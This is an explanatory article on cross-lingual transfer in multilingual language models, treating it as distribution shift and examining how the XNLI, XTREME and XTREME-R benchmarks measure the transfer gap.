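# Cross-lingual transfer as a test of distribution shift

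## What changes when a model trained in English is tested in another language?

Cross-lingual transfer means using a machine-learning model in one language for a task it learned from examples in another. To build a classifier, developers normally collect thousands of inputs and pay people to label each with the correct answer, but for most tasks such data exist only in English and a few other languages. So developers train on English, the source language, and hope that the model works in a target language such as Thai or Swahili. The transfer is called zero-shot if the training data include no labeled examples of the task in the target language. Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) used this setting in *XTREME*, a benchmark of nine tasks in 40 languages, with English as the only source. They conceded that English is not the best source for every target, but many tasks have training data only in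 English.

### Inputs, labels and translation

Testing an English-trained model in another language is a case of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and its test data. The training examples, each an input x with a label y, come from a probability distribution p(x, y), and the test examples come from another, q(x, y). Each distribution can be factored, as in p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) is how often an input occurs and p(y | x) is how likely each label is for that input. Unless p and q are related in some way, we can't guarantee anything about test accuracy. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the extreme case, in which every label flips while the inputs stay the same. Unlabeled test data would not reveal the change in that case.

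The textbook therefore separates three narrower kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule for labeling them does not, so q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y | x) = p(y | x). An example is a classifier of cats and dogs that was trained on photographs and is tested on cartoons. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, so q(y) differs from p(y), but the inputs that belong to each label look the same as before. This can happen when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes, as when Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) uses "label shift" for what the textbook calls concept shift.

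Natural language inference (NLI) shows how the distinction applies to languages. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails, contradicts or is neutral toward the second. One English pair in the XNLI benchmark is "You don't have to stay there" and "You can leave", labeled "entailment". In Swahili the pair could read "Si lazima ukae hapo" and "Unaweza kuondoka". The two versions share no words, so the input has changed almost completely. The label is the same because, in either language, someone who doesn't have to stay can leave.

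Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) designed the *XNLI* test set to change the language while keeping the labels fixed. Crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each English premise, one per label. Professional translators then translated the sentences into 14 other languages, and the researchers copied the English labels across. Every language therefore has the same mix of labels. If the translations also preserve the meaning, the copied labels remain correct and the only shift is covariate shift. Corpora collected separately by different teams don't guarantee this. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) cites an example from discourse parsing, the task of finding how the parts of a text relate. Models transferred reasonably well to new languages when dividing texts into parts but did much worse at identifying the relations, in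 part because the source and target corpora contained different proportions of each relation.

The term "covariate shift" fits a change of language a little awkwardly. Checking that p(y | x) has stayed the same requires the same x in both languages, and hardly any string of words is both an English and a Swahili sentence. The usual correction, which weights each training example by q(x)/p(x), fails for the same reason, since p(x) is zero for a Swahili sentence that could not have occurred in the English data. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) addresses the general problem that standard measures of a change in p(y | x) are ill-defined where the two sets of inputs do not overlap. It instead pairs each source input with a target input and compares labels within the pairs. Translators create such pairs by hand when they translate a test set, and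 the working assumption is that a sentence and its translation should have the same label.

Labels copied from English can stop fitting the translated sentences because of translation errors or cultural differences. In a Chinese item of XNLI, the word "upright", which in English followed from "standing", became "sitting upright", and an entailment turned into a contradiction. Conneau and colleagues judged such cases rare. As a check, they had two bilingual annotators label 100 examples each in English and French, and the annotators recovered the original consensus label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. That result is reassuring for French, a well-resourced relative of English, but it is much weaker evidence for Swahili. The same paper cites a comparison of Arabic sentences with their English translations in which people often disagreed about the sentiment, mostly for cultural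 reasons, and copied labels cannot reflect such disagreements.

### Why a classifier trained on English works on Thai at all

Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to fill in hidden words in large amounts of unlabeled text in many languages. This produces a multilingual encoder, which represents any sentence internally as vectors, or long lists of numbers. In fine-tuning, the developers add a small output layer and continue training on labeled examples of one task, which for NLI are 392,702 English sentence pairs.

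Two encoders dominate the early literature. mBERT, short for multilingual BERT, is a 12-layer network that Google pretrained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. It uses a single vocabulary of word pieces for all of them, and its training data doesn't label which language a text is in or which sentences are translations of each other. Facebook AI pretrained XLM-R in a similar way on about 2.5 terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages. Its developers used web text because Wikipedia has too little text in many smaller languages (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019, *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*).

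After fine-tuning on English alone, XLM-R correctly labeled 89.1% of XNLI's English pairs, 78.1% of the Thai pairs and 73.9% of the Swahili pairs. For mBERT the figures were 82.1%, 55.8% and 50.4%. The losses are large, especially for mBERT, but guessing among three equally common labels would give only 33%, so both models transferred some of what they learned about the task to Thai and Swahili.

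The XNLI paper already gives the usual explanation for cross-lingual transfer. If an encoder places an English sentence and its Thai translation close together in its vector space, a classifier that has learned to recognize entailment from English vectors will also recognize it from Thai ones. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, trained an encoder directly for this purpose on 223 million pairs of translated sentences. They then fitted a classifier to the English vectors and applied it unchanged to the other languages. It scored 73.9% in English and 69.2% in Thai.

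mBERT was trained without any translations, which makes its success harder to explain. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, looked for shared structure in its vectors. They ran 5,000 English sentences and their German translations through the model, computed the average difference from an English vector to its German counterpart, and added that difference to each English vector. In all but the lowest layers, the nearest German sentence was the correct translation more than half the time. The two languages seem to occupy different regions of the vector space, with sentences arranged in much the same way in each.

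Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, tested which layers of mBERT cross-lingual transfer depends on. Before fine-tuning the model on English, they replaced what two of its layers had learned in pretraining with random numbers. On parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure, resetting the lowest two layers lowered the score by 0.96 points in English and by an average of 15.77 points in other languages. Resetting the top two lowered the English score by 0.09 points and raised scores in the other languages by a point. They concluded that the lower layers align the languages with each other and that the upper layers do the task in much the same way whatever the language.

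Erasing the bottom layers hurt transfer to a new language more than transfer to a new genre. Accuracy fell by 5.82 points on French translations of the original English test sentences, but by only 0.91 on English literature. This is good evidence that a change of language differs from a change of genre in kind and not just in difficulty, since transfer to a new language depends on parts of the network that matter little for genre.

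It is less clear why the alignment arises without translations. Pires and colleagues guessed that pieces of text common to all languages, such as numbers and web addresses, act as anchors and pull the words around them into a shared space. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019), K, Wang and colleagues found that vocabulary overlap has a negligible effect and network depth matters more, which is evidence against anchors as the main cause. The alignment is also never complete. *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (2023) separates two faults that can lower a target-language score: the encoder may represent Thai poorly, or it may represent Thai well but in a way that does not align with English.

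### Resource level, family and script

How well an encoder represents a language depends partly on how much text in that language it was trained on. A language's resource level is the amount of digital text, labeled or unlabeled, that exists in it. The number of speakers is a poor guide to resource level. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares a national language that has 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles with another that has 18 million native speakers and only 5,500 articles.

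Nobody can count all the text in a language, so researchers use proxies. Hu and colleagues used the number of Wikipedia articles. Another proxy is the amount of text in a web crawl. XLM-R's training corpus had 300.8 gibibytes of English, 0.8 of Amharic and 0.1 of Oromo. These figures understate the imbalance on the web, because the corpus drew on one crawl for English and twelve for each of the other languages. Joshi and colleagues combined the number of Wikipedia pages with the number of labeled datasets in two large catalogs to sort about 2,500 languages into six classes, which later papers often cite by number.

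| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

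Swahili is in class 2. These classes are convenient but dated, and the choice of proxy for how much data a language has is open to dispute. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that web text is a better proxy than Wikipedia, provided its language is correctly identified. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found no agreed meaning.

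Languages also differ from English in family (the group with which they share an ancestor) and in script (the writing system). A language can share one of these with English but not the other. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet but belongs to the Niger-Congo family, while Bulgarian is Indo-European, like English, but uses Cyrillic. Thai differs from English in both. A new script need not be a serious obstacle. When Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT to tag parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, it tagged 91% of words correctly in Hindi, a close relative written in Devanagari. After fine-tuning on English, it tagged 87% correctly in Bulgarian but only 49% in Japanese, a gap they tentatively attributed to word order.

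### New to the task, familiar to the model

In the textbook example of distribution shift, a classifier trained on photographs is tested on cartoons and may never have processed a drawing before. XLM-R, by contrast, was pretrained on a good deal of Swahili before being fine-tuned on English NLI. Hupkes and colleagues recommend distinguishing the pretraining, training and test distributions. In these terms, the shift from English to Swahili is between fine-tuning and testing, since the model has been trained on Swahili text but not on Swahili examples labelled for the task.

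This prior exposure seems to matter a great deal. Pires and colleagues tested mBERT's part-of-speech tagging on text that mixes Hindi and English. Accuracy was 86.6% when the Hindi words were in Devanagari, as in Wikipedia, but 50.4% when they were in Latin letters, a form largely absent from the pretraining data. Exposure may not be necessary, since *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) cites work in which, after a few adjustments, transfer succeeded in languages outside the pretraining set. But benchmark designers mostly assume it. Hu and colleagues drew all 40 of their languages from the 100 largest Wikipedias, partly to ensure that existing encoders would cover them. Scores on their benchmark are therefore a doubtful guide to performance in the thousands of languages with almost no text online.

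A large language model's training data may contain the task itself in several languages, and Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, accept that training and test data cannot be cleanly separated. The source language need not be English either. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, took questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language and treated that language as the source. When asked in Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Flash could give the founding year of an organization called Kreeda Bharti, but it often got the year wrong when asked in Hebrew.

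The first thing to measure is how much accuracy a model loses outside its source language. Across the twenty models that Bajpai and colleagues tested, accuracy in the target languages rose almost linearly with accuracy in the source language. Whether behavior carries over in the same way is a separate question. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, largely with English examples. A dangerous request is just as dangerous in Swahili, so the model should still refuse it. But a model that still answers questions correctly in Swahili may or may not refuse.

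## How do XNLI and XTREME measure the transfer gap?

The transfer gap is a model's score on the English test set minus its average score on the test sets in the other languages. The meaning of this gap depends on where the test items came from. XNLI, published in 2018, has one task and uses the same items in all 15 languages. XTREME, published in 2020, combines XNLI with eight other tasks, and some of those eight have different test items for each language.

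### Building XNLI

The English training data for XNLI come from the MultiNLI dataset. Its makers had kept its test set private, so Conneau and colleagues had to collect new English examples. They took 250 premises from each of ten sources, including telephone conversations, government documents, letters and a 1922 novel. Crowdworkers who had also worked on MultiNLI wrote three hypotheses for each premise, which gave 10 × 250 × 3 = 7,500 pairs. Four other workers then labeled each pair again. For 93% of the pairs, at least three of the five votes agreed, and that majority set the final label. The researchers kept the other 7% but marked them as lacking a consensus.

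Translation into the other 14 languages brought the total to 112,500 pairs. The translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately so that the premise could not influence the wording of the hypothesis. In each language, 2,490 pairs serve as development data and 5,010 as test data.

The researchers translated English hypotheses rather than paying people to write new ones in each language, partly because speakers of different languages may understand the writing instructions differently. If Urdu speakers wrote subtler hypotheses than English speakers, a model would score lower in Urdu for reasons unrelated to transfer. Translation removes that problem, but the Urdu test then consists of translations of sentences that English speakers chose or wrote.

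The French check described earlier only partly guards against labels that translation made wrong. Its English and French samples did not overlap, so no annotator had read the English original of a French item. But each sample had only 100 items, so the margin of error on the two-point difference between English and French is about ten points either way. The check could therefore have detected a badly garbled translation, but not a loss of a few points.

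The translations also preserved some shortcuts. In every language, a translation of "no", "not" or "never" is among the two words that best predict the label "contradiction". MultiNLI has the same flaw, and in earlier work a classifier given only one sentence of each English pair still reached 53% accuracy, against 33% for guessing. So a model's transfer from English to Thai may rely partly on associating negative words with contradiction, and XNLI accuracy alone can't distinguish that association from real inference.

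### Nine tasks and 40 languages

Hu and colleagues argued that a single task is a poor basis for comparing encoders, partly because of such shortcuts. For XTREME they gathered nine existing datasets covering four types of task.

| Type | Dataset | Task | Languages | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | XNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 15 | Translated from English |
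| Classification | PAWS-X | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 7 | Translated from English |
| Structured prediction | POS | Tag each word's part of speech | 33 | Separate for each language |
| Structured prediction | NER | Mark names of people, places and organizations | 40 | Separate for each language |
| Question answering | XQuAD | Find the answer in a passage | 11 | Translated from English |
| Question answering | MLQA | Find the answer in a passage | 7 | Questions translated, passages from each Wikipedia |
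| Question answering | TyDiQA-GoldP | Find the answer in a passage | 9 | Separate for each language |
| Retrieval | BUCC | Find a sentence's translation | 5 | Pairs of parallel sentences |
| Retrieval | Tatoeba | Find a sentence's translation | 33 | Pairs of parallel sentences |

Only XTREME's named-entity task covers all 40 languages, so a language can appear in just one or two tasks. Burmese, for instance, appears in a single dataset. To compare more languages on harder tasks, XTREME also machine-translated the English tests of XNLI and XQuAD into the remaining languages. It used these versions only for analysis because machine-translated XNLI items overstated mBERT's accuracy by 2.4 points.

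The classification tasks use accuracy as their measure. Tagging uses F1, which combines the share of the model's tags that are correct with the share of the correct tags that the model found. Question answering uses both F1, which here gives partial credit to answers that partly overlap the correct one, and exact match, which gives them none.

For most tasks, developers fine-tune an encoder on the English training set, choose settings such as the learning rate on English development data, and then run the model on every test set. Choosing the settings on Thai development data would use Thai labels, so the transfer would no longer be strictly zero-shot. The retrieval tasks need no fine-tuning because the encoder's vectors are compared directly. XTREME's overall score is the average of its nine task scores, and each question-answering score is itself the average of F1 and exact match. mBERT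 scored 59.6 and XLM-R scored 68.2.

A harder successor, XTREME-R, followed in 2021, but developers still use the original procedure. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), which introduces a small encoder pretrained on 46 languages, selects the learning rate and checkpoint on English development data. Its results also show how much the average depends on which languages are tested. On eight tasks, mostly from XTREME, the encoder averaged 67.8 in the 26 test languages covered by its pretraining. The average over all the test languages was lower, at 62.7, because 16 of them were not in its pretraining data.

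### Translating the training data or the test data

Both benchmarks compare multilingual encoders with two methods that rely on machine translation. In translate-train, developers translate the English training examples into the target language, copy the labels and fine-tune on the result. In translate-test, they train on the original English data and translate each test item into English before the model classifies it, so the model can be English-only.

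Translate-train needs a large amount of translation once and, in its simplest form, a separate classifier for every language, while translate-test needs a translation every time someone uses the system. Question answering complicates translate-train because the answer is a particular stretch of the passage and can get lost when the passage is translated. Hu and colleagues put HTML tags around the answer before translating, looked for the tags afterward, and used approximate matching when the tags had vanished. This recovered more than 97% of the answers. They did not attempt translation for tagging, where every word has its own label.

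In 2018, Conneau and colleagues found that translate-test was the best method in all 14 languages. They trained recurrent networks, the standard architecture before encoders like mBERT, and the best one scored 73.7% in English. In Swahili, translate-test reached 61.8%, translate-train reached 58.2%, and a Swahili encoder trained to imitate the English one reached 55.7%.

Large multilingual encoders later seemed to overturn that result, but *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* gives good reason to think that weak translation was partly responsible. The paper tests translate-test with RoBERTa, an English-only counterpart of XLM-R. Replacing XNLI's official machine translations with those of a newer system raised average accuracy from 76.8% to 79.9%. The classifier had also been trained on English written by people but tested on machine-translated text. To reduce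 this mismatch, the researchers translated the training examples into other languages and back. They also adapted the translation system to the task. With these changes and a stronger English model, accuracy reached 86.7%, compared with 80.1% for XLM-R zero-shot and 84.3% for XLM-R with translate-train.

Translate-test won on four of the paper's six tasks. It beat translate-train by 13.7 points on a commonsense test of choosing causes and effects, but lost by 1.6 points on predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews. The paper's explanation is that reasoning tasks benefit from a better English model, while on simple tasks the noise from translation outweighs the gain from that model.

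Translate-test is a demanding baseline for claims about cross-lingual ability, since a model that knows only English can reach the same scores with the help of a translator. Translate-train is harder to interpret because its benefit doesn't come only from practice in the target language. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2020) reports that training on machine-translated data raised XNLI scores by about two points even when the data was not in the target language.

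### Calculating the gap

Suppose a test covers n languages, with s(en) as the English score and s(l) as the score in language l. The transfer gap is

G = s(en) − [sum of s(l) over the other n − 1 languages] / (n − 1).

A gap of zero means the model does as well on average in the other languages as in English. Hu and colleagues reported the following gaps, in points. The question-answering rows use exact match.

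| Dataset | mBERT | XLM-R | Translate-train | Translate-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 16.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| PAWS-X | 14.1 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| XQuAD | 25.0 | 16.3 | 17.6 | 16.3 |
| MLQA | 27.5 | 19.1 | 22.2 | 18.3 |
| TyDiQA-GoldP | 22.2 | 13.3 | 24.2 | 11.2 |
| POS | 25.5 | 24.3 | – | – |
| NER | 23.6 | 19.8 | – | – |

It is tempting to read the XNLI row as a ranking, with translate-test first and mBERT last. To see why that is a mistake, we need the scores behind the gaps. Benchmark papers usually print an average A that includes English. Since the other languages average s(en) − G, the overall average is A = s(en) − (n − 1)G/n, and so

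s(en) = A + (n − 1)G/n.

XLM-R averages 79.2 across the 15 XNLI languages, and the gap between its English score and its average on the other 14 is 10.2. Its English score should therefore be 79.2 + 14 × 10.2/15, or about 88.7, and its average on the other languages about 78.5. The paper's scores for individual languages agree almost exactly, with 88.7 in English and an average of 78.6 elsewhere.

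In one version of translate-train, the researchers fine-tuned mBERT on translations into all the languages at once. The model scored 81.9 in English and averaged 74.6 in the other languages, a gap of 7.3. XLM-R had a larger gap but was more accurate in all 15 languages, by 0.6 points in Chinese and 7.4 in Thai. The translate-train model has the smaller gap because its English score is lower, just as a model that guessed at random in every language would have no gap.

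The same check shows that two entries in the table don't match the paper's scores for individual languages. For translate-test on XNLI, the overall average and the gap imply an average of about 76 outside English, but the individual scores average only 73.5. For XLM-R on PAWS-X, the individual scores are 94.7 in English and 85.0 on average elsewhere, which gives a gap of 9.7, but the table lists 12.4. The table is reliable enough to show the broad difference between mBERT and XLM-R, but not to rank methods that are only a few points apart.

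Rankings by gap and by target-language score can still conflict for newer models. *Rethinking what Matters* (2025) compares XLM-R with Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model, after fine-tuning both on English NLI. XLM-R scored 83.5 in English and 54.6 in other languages, and Llama scored 90.2 and 56.5. Llama's gap is almost five points larger, but it is still the slightly better classifier for the other languages. Some researchers now leave English out of the reported score. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trains on English for five tasks and reports the mean score over the non-English languages.

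The gap also understates how many individual answers change, because it is a net figure. XNLI has the same items in every language, so a model's answers can be compared item by item. On the development set, Hu and colleagues found that mBERT was right in another language on 71.8% of the items it had got right in English, and did about as well as chance on those it had got wrong. With mBERT's English test accuracy of 80.8%, these rates imply that it loses about 22.8 points on items it got right in English and gains back about 6.4 by guessing correctly on the others. The net loss of 16.4 points is very close to the reported gap of 16.5.

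### Comparing with a model trained in the target language

A second measure compares an English-trained model's score in a target language, such as Korean, with the score of the same encoder fine-tuned on examples in that language. XTREME allows this comparison for the three tasks that have training data in the target languages. On named entity recognition, mBERT averaged 62.2 after training on English and 88.3 after training in each language.

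The two yardsticks can disagree about which language loses more. Here are mBERT's F1 scores on TyDiQA-GoldP, where it scored 75.3 in English.

| Language | Trained on English | Trained in the language | Points below English | Points below in-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 62.2 | 80.5 | 13.1 | 18.3 |
| Korean | 58.8 | 59.0 | 16.5 | 0.2 |
| Telugu | 49.6 | 80.2 | 25.7 | 30.6 |

The English-trained model scores 16.5 points lower on the Korean test than on the English test, and 13.1 points lower on the Arabic test. But it scores only 0.2 points below a model trained in Korean, compared with 18.3 points below one trained in Arabic. The drop from English equals the in-language model's shortfall against the English score plus the English-trained model's shortfall against the in-language model. This is 16.3 + 0.2 for Korean and −5.2 + 18.3 for Arabic. The first Arabic figure is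 negative because the Arabic-trained model did better on the Arabic test than the English-trained model did on the English test.

The transfer gap shows how much worse a system works for Korean users than for English ones. The distance to an in-language model is more useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for Korean labels. For mBERT, a small labeling budget would have been well spent on tagging but largely wasted on question answering. With 1,000 labeled examples in each language, it reached 77.9 on named entities, well above its zero-shot 62.2, and 87.6 on part-of-speech tagging, close to the 89.8 it reached with the full training sets. On TyDiQA-GoldP, 1,000 examples gave 58.7, slightly below the 59.7 from training on 3,696 English ones.

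However, an in-language model does not necessarily show the best score achievable in that language. The Korean-trained model scored only 59.0, but mBERT trained on all nine languages together scored 68.9 in Korean. The tiny gap in the table may therefore reflect a weak Korean-trained model more than excellent transfer.

*Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* divides the zero-shot score by the in-language score instead of subtracting. On the figures above, the ratio is about 1.00 for Korean and 0.62 for Telugu. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) adds a lower bound, the score of a model that was never pretrained on the target language. Transfer then counts as good only if the zero-shot score is close to that of a model trained in the target language and well above the lower bound. The lower bound guards against crediting pretraining for items that a model could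 get right without knowing the language.

XNLI has no natively written training data in its target languages, so this measure needs a substitute. *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* uses machine translation to supply one. It compares XLM-R trained on translated data with XLM-R trained on English, testing both on translated data. It then subtracts from the difference an estimate of the loss caused by the mismatch between original and translated text. The remaining difference is the loss from imperfect alignment between the two languages. In most of the six tasks, this loss was small compared with the loss from XLM-R's weaker ability in the target language, which training in that language would not remove.

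The 26-point difference on named entities seems to point the opposite way, possibly because tagging depends on details of individual words, while all six of those tasks involve choosing a label or an answer for a whole text. The in-language training data for named entities also came from the same Wikipedia as the test data, so those models had the advantage of training on similar material as well as in the same language.

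### Why gaps on different tasks are not comparable

XLM-R's gap is 10.2 points on XNLI and 24.3 on part-of-speech tagging. Hu and colleagues suggested that the small gaps on classification may mean those tasks leave less room for progress. They also warned in a footnote that scores on tagging, named entity recognition, MLQA and TyDiQA-GoldP are not directly comparable across languages, because the test sets differ.

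The trouble is that differences in difficulty get mixed in with differences in transfer. Imagine a perfect English version of an Indonesian test set. The gap between English and Indonesian is then the sum of two parts:

- the score on the original English test minus the score on the English version of the Indonesian test
- the score on that English version minus the score on the Indonesian test itself

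The gap between a model's score in English and its score in another language combines any difference in the difficulty of the test items with the loss from changing the language. In a parallel test set like XNLI, the difference in difficulty is zero because the items are translations of the English ones. When people collect items separately in each language, the size of that difference is unknown. On TyDiQA-GoldP, XLM-R scored 77.4 in Indonesian and 71.5 in English, even though its training examples for the task were in English. The Indonesian items were probably easier, which is much more likely than XLM-R having learned the task better in Indonesian. Hu and colleagues suggested that the Indonesian Wikipedia passages may be simpler.

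Transfer gaps may not be comparable even between two parallel test sets, because the sets can cover different languages. PAWS-X has six target languages, all European or East Asian with large Wikipedias, while XNLI's 14 include Swahili and Urdu. The largest possible gap also differs between tasks. Guessing scores about 33% on XNLI, so mBERT, which scores 80.8% in English, could lose at most about 47 points before falling to chance. On XQuAD, a guess almost never matches the answer exactly, so mBERT could lose all 72 points of its English exact-match score. Some of the apparent ease of transfer in classification could come from its higher chance score.

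Even on a single task, the gap can be an unstable measure of transfer. In *Measuring Cross-Lingual Transferability of Multilingual Transformers on Sentence Classification*, Chi, Huang and Mao (2023) computed it on XNLI for three encoders at many points during fine-tuning. A smaller version of XLM-R had the lowest gap from English to Urdu, the related encoder InfoXLM had the lowest from Urdu to English, and the large XLM-R had the lowest from Urdu to Chinese. The gap sometimes rose and sometimes fell during fine-tuning, and it could be negative.

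An alternative measure, IGAP, compares models that have learned the task equally well. It measures how much a model's error rises when its training examples are translated from the source language, taking the smallest rise among saved versions of the model with about the same training error. Because both errors are measured on the same examples, differences in difficulty can't affect the gap. From English to the other XNLI languages, IGAP was 34.9 points for mBERT, 21.1 for the smaller XLM-R and 13.1 for the large one.

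The case for IGAP rests partly on its smoother and more consistent curves, which are weak evidence that it measures the right thing. In a better test, Chi and colleagues attached arbitrary labels to pairs of translated sentences, measured how well a model transferred those labels from one language to another, and used the result to predict which XNLI languages would do better. They ordered 75.5% of language pairs correctly, against 65.3% for the best method based on distances between vectors. This could help where a language has translations but no labeled data. But IGAP added little for choosing among models on XNLI, because it ranked the five encoders they compared in the same order as average accuracy in the target languages did.

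## Has progress exhausted XTREME and XTREME-R?

XTREME has a public leaderboard that ranks research teams' submissions by their average score on the nine tasks. Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021) reported in *XTREME-R* that the top average had reached 81.4 by April 2021, up from 55.8 for XLM, the weakest of the original baselines. The top submission was less than 12 points below the estimated human score, whereas XLM-R, the strongest baseline, had been about 25 points below it.

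### How much of the rise was retrieval

Sentence retrieval, or finding a sentence's translation, improved far more than any other kind of task. mBERT scored 47.7 on it, and by 2021 VECO, an encoder from Alibaba, scored 92.7. Two of the nine equally weighted tasks are retrieval tasks, so this 45-point rise added 45 × 2/9 = 10 points to the average, or about two-fifths of the total rise of 25.6.

That figure is rough because it mixes scores from different models. Google Research's leaderboard lists each model's scores by type of task, so we can also compare XLM-R directly with ERNIE-M, an encoder that Baidu submitted in January 2021, and with VECO 2.0, the leader in 2023.

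| Type of task | XLM-R | ERNIE-M | VECO 2.0 | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 82.8 | 87.9 | 90.8 | 95.1 |
| Structured prediction | 69.0 | 75.6 | 84.6 | 97.0 |
| Question answering | 62.3 | 72.3 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| Retrieval | 61.6 | 91.9 | 94.9 | – |
| Average | 68.2 | 80.9 | 85.8 | 93.3 |

Retrieval accounted for 6.7 of the 12.7 points that ERNIE-M gained over XLM-R, question answering for 3.3, structured prediction for 1.5 and classification for 1.1. Retrieval then had little room to improve. It accounted for only 0.7 of the 4.9 points between ERNIE-M and VECO 2.0, while structured prediction accounted for 2.0.

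The jump in retrieval came largely from a change in pretraining. mBERT and XLM-R were trained to fill in hidden words, which did little to teach them to compare whole sentences. Later encoders also learned from pairs of translated sentences, and some were trained directly to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, which is almost the retrieval test itself. This training can greatly improve retrieval while barely improving transfer on other tasks. *VECO 2.0* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) added such an objective to a small model while keeping its data and number of training steps fixed. The model's score on BUCC, one of the two retrieval tasks, rose from 23.4 to 48.9, but its XNLI accuracy rose by only 1.2 points and its part-of-speech tagging score by less than half a point.

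The leaderboard also overstates progress in zero-shot transfer, because most of the top models had been fine-tuned on machine-translated training data as well as on English. VECO 2.0 scored 75.2 when fine-tuned on English alone. Its leaderboard score of 85.8 came from a larger model with what Zhang and colleagues call a "fine-tuning and ensemble strategy". The smaller model is the same size as XLM-R and beat it by 7.0 points, 5.0 of them from retrieval. Its transfer gap was a point smaller than XLM-R's on XNLI and a point larger on MLQA.

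The human score is also approximate. Hu and colleagues had no human estimate for retrieval or named entities, and they took the estimates for XNLI and XQuAD from the English datasets they are based on. The human average of 93.3 matches a simple average of the three human scores in the table, whereas the models' averages include retrieval. Averaged over the same three task types, VECO 2.0 scores 84.2, which is about 9 points below the human score instead of 7.5. It trailed humans by about 4 points on XNLI and PAWS-X, but by 10.7 on MLQA and 11.7 on part-of-speech tagging, so classification was close to exhausted by 2023, while tagging still had room for improvement.

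### Harder tasks in XTREME-R

Ruder and colleagues designed XTREME-R to shift attention to the tasks that were still difficult. They dropped PAWS-X and BUCC, which had little room left for improvement and covered only a few languages, with little diversity among them. They kept the other seven tasks and added three.

The first new task is XCOPA, a test of commonsense reasoning in which the model reads a premise and decides which of two sentences is causally connected to it. XCOPA is a translation of an English test into 11 languages. The best model at the time scored 94.8% on the English test, but the best score on XCOPA was around 70%.

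The other two are retrieval tasks with candidates in many languages, whereas in the older tasks all the candidates were in one language. In LAReQA, each question has 11 correct answers, one in each of 11 languages, in a pool of about 13,000 sentences. The model should rank all 11 above every wrong sentence, so for a German question the correct answer in Thai has to rank above a wrong answer in German. In Mewsli-X, the model gets a mention of a person, place or other entity from a news article in one of 11 languages and has to find the description of that entity among a million descriptions in 50 languages. Both tasks use mAP@20, which is high when the correct items are near the top of the first 20 results.

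XLM-R scored 83.6 on Mewsli-X when the mention and the description were in the same language, but only 35.5 when they were in different languages. On LAReQA the corresponding scores were 57.1 and 28.7. A model can thus place translations close together but place sentences in the same language even closer.

XTREME-R also added ten languages: Azerbaijani, Cusco Quechua, Gujarati, Haitian Creole, Lithuanian, Polish, Punjabi, Romanian, Ukrainian and Wolof. Some have very little test data. Wolof appears only in part-of-speech tagging.

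Ruder and colleagues fine-tuned three baseline models on English. The largest was mT5-XXL, a Google model with 13 billion parameters that gives its answers as text. The question-answering rows below show F1 scores.

| Task | mBERT | XLM-R | mT5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 66.5 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| XCOPA | 56.1 | 69.2 | 74.9 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 70.9 | 75.0 | 71.5 |
| Named entities | 62.7 | 64.4 | 68.8 |
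| XQuAD | 65.1 | 77.2 | 81.5 |
| MLQA | 61.3 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| TyDiQA-GoldP | 58.4 | 64.3 | 80.1 |
| Mewsli-X | 38.6 | 45.7 | 41.7 (frozen) |
| LAReQA | 21.6 | 40.7 | 24.7 (frozen) |
| Tatoeba | 43.3 | 77.3 | 45.7 |
| Overall | 54.1 | 65.3 | 64.6 |

mT5-XXL is more than 20 times the size of XLM-R and beat it on six of the seven tasks outside retrieval, by almost 16 points on TyDiQA-GoldP. It was worse at tagging parts of speech and far worse at retrieval, so it ended up slightly behind overall. Ruder and colleagues took this as a sign that tagging and retrieval need advances other than scale. For retrieval the evidence is weak. They lacked the computing power to fine-tune mT5-XXL for Mewsli-X and LAReQA, so they used vectors from a frozen model, and they warned that those scores are not directly comparable with the others.

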